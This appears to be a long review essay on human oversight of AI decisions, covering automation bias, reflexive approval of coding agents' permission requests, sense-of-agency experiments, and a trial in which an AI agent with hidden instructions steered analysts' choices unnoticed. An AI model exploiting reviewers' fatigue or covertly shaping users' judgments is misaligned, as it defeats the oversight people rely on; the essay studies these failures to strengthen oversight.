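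The reviewer cannot correct any of this unless she learns what happened afterwards, and even then she may not. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often remained highly confident after missing a defect, and they did not adjust their confidence after seeing how the previous round turned out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned screen helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A reviewer's confidence that she has checked something properly is therefore weak evidence that she has.

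The last step is loss of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent finding that students using AI coding agents completed tasks better at first but understood the code less well. This finding may not apply to experienced caseworkers, since the students were still learning to program and it is unclear how fast an established skill fades.

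A reviewer who lacks the skill to judge a case can read the whole file and still contribute nothing. HMRC thought its temporary staff could not carry out the payroll check, so giving them the records would not have been enough. Such a reviewer might honestly report that she read the file and agreed with the system, without realising that she could not have recognised a reason to disagree.

A caseworker's memory may mislead her as well. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios and describe how they had reached their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. Similarly, a caseworker who usually checks claimants' employment could remember checking it on a file where she didn't.

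### Approving what AI agents do

Developers who use AI coding agents can go through these steps in an afternoon. The agents write software and run commands on the developer's computer, and many ask permission first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five such requests a day with one who gets five hundred and is primed to click "Approve" by the three-hundredth. This comparison is hypothetical, but the makers of one agent have published real figures.

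Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may examine plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to object to than a routine command does.

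Anthropic also described an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the approval requests, and 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company used these results to defend replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Part of the decline may also arise because people who click quickly get through more requests. Even so, everyone faced a request that deserved refusal, so the experiment could measure how often people wrongly approved one, which an approval rate cannot do.

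*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also reports routine approval among developers. In its survey of 203 users of coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem were more likely to approve this way than the others (70% versus 43%). Since these developers admitted that they often did not look closely, people can approve routinely without holding a false belief about their own part in the decision.

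Sometimes reading the approval request closely would not have helped much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For instance, a developer can refuse to let an agent run a short script, but if she allows it, she also allows everything inside it without knowing what that is.

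Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them, or, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces more material than she can read. She starts to approve by habit, gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes less able to spot mistakes. If developers train the next model on users' approvals, they may reward confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make careful review even harder.

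The early steps of this argument fit the evidence from Anthropic and the survey. The training loop is more speculative, and the three researchers call it only "potential". They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts. The difference is real, but some adaptation may already be happening. In usage records cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading individual requests so they can watch the work as a whole.

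Amazon has similarly criticised constant approval. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* relayed an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions are soon "doing a poor job". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more measured in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises its advice to the US standards agency NIST. AWS warns that if every action needs approval, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and liability shifts to people "placed in a position to fail". It would keep human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions or changes to important data.

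Amazon seemed to move in the opposite direction in March 2026, when its retail website had four serious incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026) reported on the company's response in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. The two positions are compatible, because a few reviews by people with the right skills, where a mistake would have serious consequences, are quite different from an approval request before every command.

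AWS also proposes that organisations record what an agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and relax their controls on the agent after "sustained alignment". The record of outcomes is essential because, if people have been approving by reflex, their agreement with the agent is no evidence that the controls should be relaxed.

### Agreement that a good system deserves

A high approval rate does not show that people have stopped judging. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%, the same share that Claude Code's users approve. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the mistakes.

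It can even be sensible not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours. Checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). The same reasoning made obedience the best strategy for the cheese-factory operator. However, it depends on who is harmed by missed errors. The caseworker saves time by not checking, but it is the claimant who loses income, so she may stop checking at an error rate that he would find far too high.

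Other evidence suggests that people don't normally agree with AI blindly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US military cadets and members of the public were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to follow wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts tasks resembling their real work. Many of the more alarming results came from online workers with no stake in the answer. But the experts knew they were in a study, so they were unlikely to approve requests unread, as someone might after reviewing hundreds of them at work.

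To tell justified agreement from rubber-stamping, an organisation has to examine cases where the system was right separately from those where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for a set of questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

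In an office where nobody learns the right answer for months, planted errors can serve the same purpose. The department can give a caseworker invented claims with deliberately wrong recommendations and see whether she catches them. She must also get invented claims with correct recommendations, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. The planted errors must also resemble the ones that matter. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A department that planted only typing mistakes would therefore badly overestimate how well its staff catch more serious errors.

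A log of which files a reviewer opened helps explain why she missed an error. If she approved a planted error without opening the file, and the screen alone gave her no grounds for a judgement, she was rubber-stamping. If she opened the file and still missed a plain contradiction, automation bias or lack of skill is more likely. Review time is harder to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found defects tended to spend longer on the task, but Beck and colleagues found that workers averaged 55 seconds per figure whether their answer was right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise when cases get harder. The second pattern is probably more informative, because experience also makes reviewers faster at easy cases.

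A drawback of these measurements is that they also monitor employees. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that managers could use them to assess performance and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. A caseworker who knows that the office times her can leave each file open while she does something else. Planted errors are harder to game. If she learned that she had missed eight out of ten, she would also have better evidence of her own part in the office's decisions than her memory of approving them.

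## Why people feel less responsible when they only approve

A caseworker who suspends benefit payments without opening the files has good reason to feel that the system is deciding. But she may feel the same way even if she reads every page, if her role has been reduced to pressing a button. Psychologists study this through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Some of their experiments put people in a similar position, where a machine makes the choice and the person presses a key to carry it out.

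### Where the feeling of control comes from

For years the main explanation was the "comparator model", which Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) describe in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*. When a person moves, her brain predicts what she will see, hear and feel as a result. If the prediction matches what happens, she feels that she did it, and if it doesn't, the feeling weakens.

The model explains how people recognise their own movements, but Wen and colleagues think it is less good at explaining how they recognise their effects on the outside world. In one experiment, participants kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached through the sleeves of their smocks. Participants who heard instructions for each movement in advance felt some control over the experimenter's hands, although their brains had sent no command to compare with the result. People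 also feel strongly in control when they reach an intended goal, even if the details of the movement don't match their prediction.

The caseworker expects the payment to stop after she approves, but it stops overnight and she never sees it happen, so her brain has little to compare with what she expected. Longer delays between an action and its effect generally weaken the sense of agency, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of research on people working with machines.

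People's sense of agency also depends on what happens while they are choosing. Pagliari and colleagues describe experiments that flashed cues too briefly for people to notice. When the cue matched the key they went on to press, people reported more control over the result, apparently because choosing had been easier. In another experiment, participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. A recommendation may therefore strengthen the sense of agency by making the choice easier, but weaken it by leaving very little to choose.

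Finally, the brain seems to judge who caused an event from any available clues, including the setting. The words "The system recommends" at the top of a screen are presumably a clue that the reviewer isn't the cause.

The caseworker knows that she pressed the button, but she is unsure whether the decision was hers. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes the experience of making a decision from the experiences of moving one's body and causing an outcome, and argues that researchers have rarely measured the first. In most experiments on automation, researchers ask people whether they caused an outcome, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether people feel that they decided.

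### Ratings and time estimates

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they had or how responsible they feel. Their answers depend on memory and reasoning as well as feeling, and some people may understate their part to avoid blame. Wen and colleagues also warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same.

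Intentional binding is a measure meant to avoid these problems. When someone presses a key and a tone follows a moment later, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger twitch instead, this shortening disappears. Researchers therefore treat the shortening as an indirect sign that the person feels she caused the tone.

In the original method, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. They also do this for key presses without a tone and tones without a key press, which gives the researcher a baseline. A participant might time a lone press and a lone tone correctly, but when her press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, place the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. She then perceives the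 gap as 190 milliseconds.

In many later studies, participants estimate the gap. This measure is attractive because participants have little reason to distort a time estimate to look good. But the estimates are so noisy that researchers have to average many of them, so they can't use binding to tell how a reviewer felt about one decision.

### The autopilot experiment

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Its 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in flying. Each watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen until another aircraft appeared in its path. To avoid a collision, someone had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers varied how much of this work the system did.

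| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

The third level closely resembles the caseworker's situation. The system has worked out what to do and prepared it, but nothing happens until the person presses the button.

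A message then told participants whether they had avoided the other aircraft. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. They did this nine times at each level and then rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, their ratings fell and their delay estimates grew longer, which means binding weakened.

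Participants felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre at the third level than at the second, even though the system had already chosen the heading at both. At the third level they lost only the work of turning the wheel, and perhaps the chance to set a different heading. How much people feel they caused an outcome may therefore depend partly on how much they do with their hands. If so, a caseworker who had to type out each suspension might feel more responsible than one who clicked, even if both had accepted the recommendation without thinking.

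Thirteen people is a very small sample, and each gave only one rating per level of automation. The rating scale had four points and there were four levels, so anyone inclined to give each level a different rating could easily do so. The binding result is also odd, because automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, although other studies have found binding to be weaker at long delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

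In later studies, people's sense of control did not always decline steadily as automation increased. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected some of their error. People felt more in control with moderate help than with none, and the feeling began to decline only when the computer was correcting more than 90% of the error. Participants moved the joystick throughout and saw the cursor follow the target well, so they could take credit for both the activity and the success. Someone who only presses an "engage" button does much less, which may be why the autopilot users' sense of control declined sooner.

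*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes three experiments in which people reported a lower sense of agency at higher levels of automation, but a higher one when the automation was more reliable. Reviewers could therefore feel more in control after their office replaces a poor system with a good one, even though a better system usually needs less from them.

### When one option is left

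In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less responsible for a crash when the AI left them one action instead of six, but not when it left them two or four. This suggests that how responsible people feel doesn't simply depend on how much choice they have.

Participants with one option also felt that they had less to do with causing the crash and knew less about the situation. The lower knowledge rating is surprising because every group watched the same videos and saw all six actions, with the unavailable ones greyed out. Participants with nothing to choose may have paid less attention, which would fit their faster responses. If so, they were right that they knew less, because the lack of choice had reduced their understanding.

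Participants who felt less responsible did not clearly hold the developer or the AI more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in every group. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the group given one option and the group given six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that a designer who knows this may be tempted to keep a useless second option on the screen, a "pseudo-choice", so that the overseer feels responsible without having any real control. They agree with Sterz and colleagues that this kind of oversight should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act. They also think it would be unreasonable to hold a person responsible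 if the AI had left her one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

The last emergency in the experiment came close to testing pseudo-choices, although that was not the aim, since the AI always removed the worst actions first. The researchers made every action in that round fail so that everyone would experience a crash before filling in the questionnaire. Participants presumably didn't know that they couldn't prevent the crash, and those with two or more options felt more responsible than those with one. Options that achieve nothing may therefore be enough to make people feel responsible, if they look as though they might work.

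The difference may have another cause. In the first nine rounds, the one-option group's only available action was always the right one, so its members could hardly go wrong. The other groups made more mistakes, and some of their members had probably crashed the drone through their own choices before the last round. They may have been thinking of those crashes when they said how responsible they felt.

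### Acting under orders

A caseworker whose manager tells her to suspend every flagged claim also has only one permitted action, though she could press the other button. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied people in this position in *Only giving orders?*. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as agent, commander and victim. On each trial, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, and the other did neither. For 60 trials, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. For another 60, the commander stood beside her and told her which key to press, and both of them earned five cents for each shock.

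Agents rated their responsibility at 89% on average when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. Binding also weakened under orders: agents estimated the delay between the key press and a tone at 437 milliseconds when they chose and 487 when they obeyed. A later experiment, *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, found the same effect on time estimates in participants who played only the agent and so never expected a shock themselves.

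Caspar and colleagues tested whether the agency that the agents lost passed to the commanders, and by the binding measure it did not. Commanders' estimates of the delay were nearly the same when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they only watched (475). The researchers call this the "socially pessimistic" result, in which neither the person who gives the order nor the one who carries it out feels agency for the harm. Commanders also ordered slightly more shocks than they had given as free agents, 31.6 out of 60 compared with 29.2.

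Commanders rated their own responsibility at 81.5%, not significantly lower than free agents' ratings. Most of them evidently knew they were responsible for the shocks, whatever their time estimates implied.

An AI's recommendation is weaker than an order from someone standing next to you, so it should reduce felt responsibility by less, unless the office treats recommendations as orders. Even the ordered agents, who had been told exactly which key to press, rated their own responsibility at 41% on average.

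### When ratings and binding disagree

The commanders' high ratings and weak binding are one of several cases in which the two measures conflict. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) report another in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Fifty people played an online game in which they pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved in that direction to win or lose points. In some rounds they chose the direction with the arrow keys, and in others they could press only the space bar and the computer chose at random.

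Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice, an effect called binding, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to their ratings. They mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had. Comparing binding with the ratings is a little unfair, because the second gap began with the computer's voice and not with anything the participant did.

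In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss found that the measures moved in opposite directions. Their participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a simple program shown as a cartoon face, which could also stop the circle. Bobby was set to act on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was nearly full size.

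The researchers looked only at trials in which participants had stopped the circle themselves. In the first experiment, with 123 people, the average control rating was 69 out of 100 when they worked alone and 63 when Bobby could have stepped in. In the second, with 102 people, it fell from 72 to 62. The ratings showed no clear effect when Bobby only watched. Binding, however, became stronger with Bobby. Participants reproduced the delay after their key press at 98% of its true length when alone and 91% with Bobby in the first experiment, and at 89% and 84% in the second.

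Le and colleagues suggest that the two measures reflect different processes. With Bobby present, participants had to consider what he might do, which made the decision harder and left them feeling less in control when they thought about it afterwards. But pressing the key was also more of a choice because they could have left the job to him, and this may have strengthened the automatic link between the action and its effect. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for stronger binding is modest. The researchers' own analysis found only "anecdotal" support for it in the first experiment, and the pooled result from both experiments just reached the usual threshold. The evidence for lower ratings was far stronger.

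*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a different kind of split among military cadets. The cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without an AI, with an aggressive one and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, while an implicit measure of agency rose with the moral difficulty of the case, not with the AI's involvement. Because the two measures changed for different reasons, this is weaker evidence of a conflict than the experiments with Bobby.

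*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports the result that fits worst with the autopilot experiment. Thirty-four people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On half of the trials, the system chose the arrow and the participant had to press it, like a reviewer who may only approve. When the system gave no indication of its confidence, binding was stronger for the system's choices than for the participants' own. People underestimated the delay before a sound by about 156 milliseconds when the system had chosen and 121 when they had.

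When the system did display its confidence, it no longer mattered who had chosen, and binding was strongest with the least reliable system. Vantrepotte and colleagues think binding may reflect how much mental effort people put into a task, since an unreliable system demands more effort. This would also explain why reliability seemed to weaken binding in their experiment but raised people's ratings in Chen and Zhang's experiments.

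| Study | What changed | Ratings | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | The system took over more of the task | Fell | Weakened |
| Caspar and colleagues | The agent received orders | Fell | Weakened |
| Didion and colleagues | The computer chose the direction | Fell | No clear change |
| Le and colleagues | A partner could also act | Fell | Strengthened |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | The system chose, without showing its confidence | Not collected | Strengthened |

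The ratings fell in every study in the table that collected them, but the binding results varied widely. Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency at all. Le and colleagues cite evidence that people also perceive a shorter gap between two events when one causes the other without anyone intending it. One experiment found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, but a later one found the opposite. Kong adds that predictability and attention may also produce the effect.

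This makes binding a poor guide to who people think decided. Disowning a decision is a belief, so a reviewer who holds it should be able to say so when asked, and a time estimate can't show whether she thinks she could have refused. The weakened binding in the autopilot experiment is also only weak second confirmation that people felt less in control, since another task might have produced stronger binding.

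Ratings are also imperfect measures. In the first experiment with Bobby, participants also watched a circle that stopped by itself. They had no control over it, but still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. Two reviewers who both rate their responsibility at 60 may mean quite different things, so comparing one person's ratings across situations is safer than interpreting a single rating.

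### Less control, or a false belief?

In most of these experiments, people felt less responsible when they really had less control. The autopilot's users did less of the work at each successive level, and Berberian and colleagues write that the ratings "follow the facts of agency". The drone operators with one option could only choose whether to act. The ordered agents were carrying out someone else's decision. Even the cadets, who could always make up their own minds, decided differently depending on the AI, so their own judgement probably contributed less than when they worked alone.

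The experiments with Bobby come closest to showing that people misjudge their own control. Participants could stop the circle whenever they liked, and the lower ratings came from trials in which they did. But their key press also mattered slightly less than when they were alone, because Bobby might have stopped the circle if they had waited. A drop of five or ten points could fairly reflect that difference. Nobody can say whether the drop was too large, because there is no correct rating to compare it with.

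A caseworker who has felt less responsible since the office installed the system may therefore be right. To show that she is wrong, a researcher would have to measure how much her judgement contributed, as Douer and Meyer did with their factory inspectors, and find that she underestimates it. The researcher would need a separate question about her authority, because asking how much she caused or controlled is different from asking whether she could have decided otherwise. A participant in the autopilot experiment might have rated herself 1 out of 3 for causing the manoeuvre and still have known that she could have left the button alone.

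## Why people claim decisions that the system shaped

People who only press a button tend to feel less responsible, while those who talk a problem through with an AI may overestimate their own part in the decision. An analyst who spends an hour questioning an AI agent and then writes the report herself can easily believe that the conclusions are her own. To find out whether she is right, researchers need to know what she would have concluded if the agent had argued for something else.

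### The coin-flip trial

Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial. They gave 50 analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means estimating what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

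Each analyst had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Compare how much their productivity changed |
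| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Each decision had two options that a competent analyst could defend. For each participant and decision, a coin flip that participants did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

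On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's support for an option therefore made participants 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than if the agent had supported the other option. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of these decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever way it landed.

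Having an opinion gave people only limited protection from the agent's influence. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more than when it agreed. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a trial with 50 participants could easily miss a modest difference.

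Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that the agent had been assigned a side.

The half of the analysts who claimed ownership of the final recommendation may have been right about that step, because the agent's preference mattered least there. The agent's support for extending or ending the service shifted the recommendation by 17 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the agent had no effect.

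However, the earlier steps had largely determined what she would find. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore draw her own conclusion from her final estimate without noticing how much the agent had shaped that estimate.

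The trial did not establish whether the agent could also talk people into ignoring their own results. Participants were 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their estimate when the agent favoured that policy, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

The 15% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst justifying a statistical method will normally describe its merits without mentioning the lecturer who taught it to her, and nobody would accuse her of hiding the lecturer's influence. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately, but their answers usually left out where their reasons had come from.

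The researchers registered their analysis plan, which guards against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but only after the first 17 participants had started. This casts little doubt on a 72-point effect, though it would matter more for a borderline one. The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

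Unlike most agents, this one was instructed to take a side. But when the researchers ran it without that instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who use the same agent in their ordinary work may therefore all get the same advice, and each may mistake the others' agreement for independent support.

Even so, IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An analyst who used the agent had good reason to be proud of her report, even if she had settled fewer of its open questions than she thought.

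### Reasons that people find afterwards

An analyst can leave out the agent's part without lying, because people often don't know what caused their choices. When asked for a reason, they tend to give one that would make the choice sensible. Nisbett and Wilson argued this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), using an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it.

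People can even explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

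The experiment shows that a fluent, specific reason is poor evidence of what produced a choice. The analysts' case differs in that nobody swapped their choices, and a statistical method deserves more thought than a photograph. But an hour with an AI agent also gives people plenty of fluent, specific reasons. If someone asks the analyst why she measured yield per hectare, she can give the plausible answer that the agent supplied half an hour earlier.

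In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students inspect a house and estimate its value, and varied the listing price they were given. When the listing price was $18,000 higher, the agents' valuations were about $7,400 higher, or 41% of the difference, compared with 48% for the students. According to The Transmitter, the students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

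The Transmitter takes this to mean that experience only gave the agents a more convincing story. But the agents may have known that professionals should value a house without relying on the asking price, and denied using it to protect their reputations. If so, some were misleading the researchers rather than themselves. The experiment shows that the price influenced them, but not that their denials were sincere.

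Cornelißen sees an effect similar to anchoring, the pull of a first number, in the coin-flip trial. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. This could help explain over-claiming, because an analyst who gives up her own view for the agent's can remember changing her mind, but she has no such memory if the agent's view was the first she considered.

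### Confidence from someone else's answer

People with no opinion can also say so, but they rarely do when an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

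In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for the AI's answer. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the later experiments earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
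|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, so the AI cannot merely have filled gaps in their knowledge. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

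Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and someone who had found AI reliable on other trivia could reasonably trust it on these questions. The researchers asked "How confident are you about your answer?", and a participant could reply "very" because she trusted the AI, without thinking that she knew the answer herself.

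Having money at stake made people slightly more cautious. In experiment 2 they consulted the AI on average on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, so some evidently had doubts about it, but their confidence still averaged 74.

People could start to over-claim decisions if they lose track of whose knowledge made them confident. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things themselves. A reviewer who would have said "I can't tell from this file" may feel sure after seeing an AI recommendation, and later remember only that she was sure. The film experiments didn't test what people remembered.

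People may claim decisions that an AI shaped even when the choices are moral ones that they care about. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants answered moral dilemmas after hearing either four actors on a video call, who all gave the same answer, or a robotic voice that they took for an AI. Each participant answered aloud and then on a private form. With the actors, the two answers differed 56% of the time, so people who went along with the group often knew that they disagreed. With an AI that gave reasons, the answers differed only 2.6% of the time. In interviews, some of these participants described the AI as a guide or a confirmation but felt that the decision was still theirs.

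The researchers conclude that the AI's reasoning changed people's minds, about as much as the group had changed its members' answers. Their measure makes this uncertain. As the paper describes it, answers closer to those of an uninfluenced control group count as more conformity, although the AI's answers were meant to contradict the control group's. This may be an error in the description, but the size of the effect depends on how conformity was actually scored. The match between spoken and private answers doesn't settle the question either. They matched even more often, 99.2% of the time, when the AI gave no reasons, and the researchers think those participants had followed their own opinions.

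The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence on them. This is better evidence of over-claiming than the interviews because it compares the actual influence with what people believed it was.

### Has a persuaded person decided?

Some of the analysts might reply that they did decide, because they heard a good argument and accepted it. They might compare themselves to a doctor who accepts a colleague's argument but still makes the decision.

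This is a fair defence of an analyst who understood why yield per hectare suited the question and could justify using it. Turner sets a slightly higher standard for signing an analysis. He wants to be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change with different choices.

Many participants in the coin-flip trial probably fell short of Turner's standard. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may have had a good reason for choosing an option, but they had little basis for preferring it to the one they rejected.

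Even an analyst who met the standard could be wrong about the agent's influence. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have heard an honest case for the opposite option, and most participants who heard that case accepted it. She found her option acceptable because of the argument, but she ended up with that option because of the coin toss. "I judged this method to be sound" can therefore be true even if "I would have chosen it anyway" is false. An analyst is over-claiming only if she believes the second statement, or something like it.

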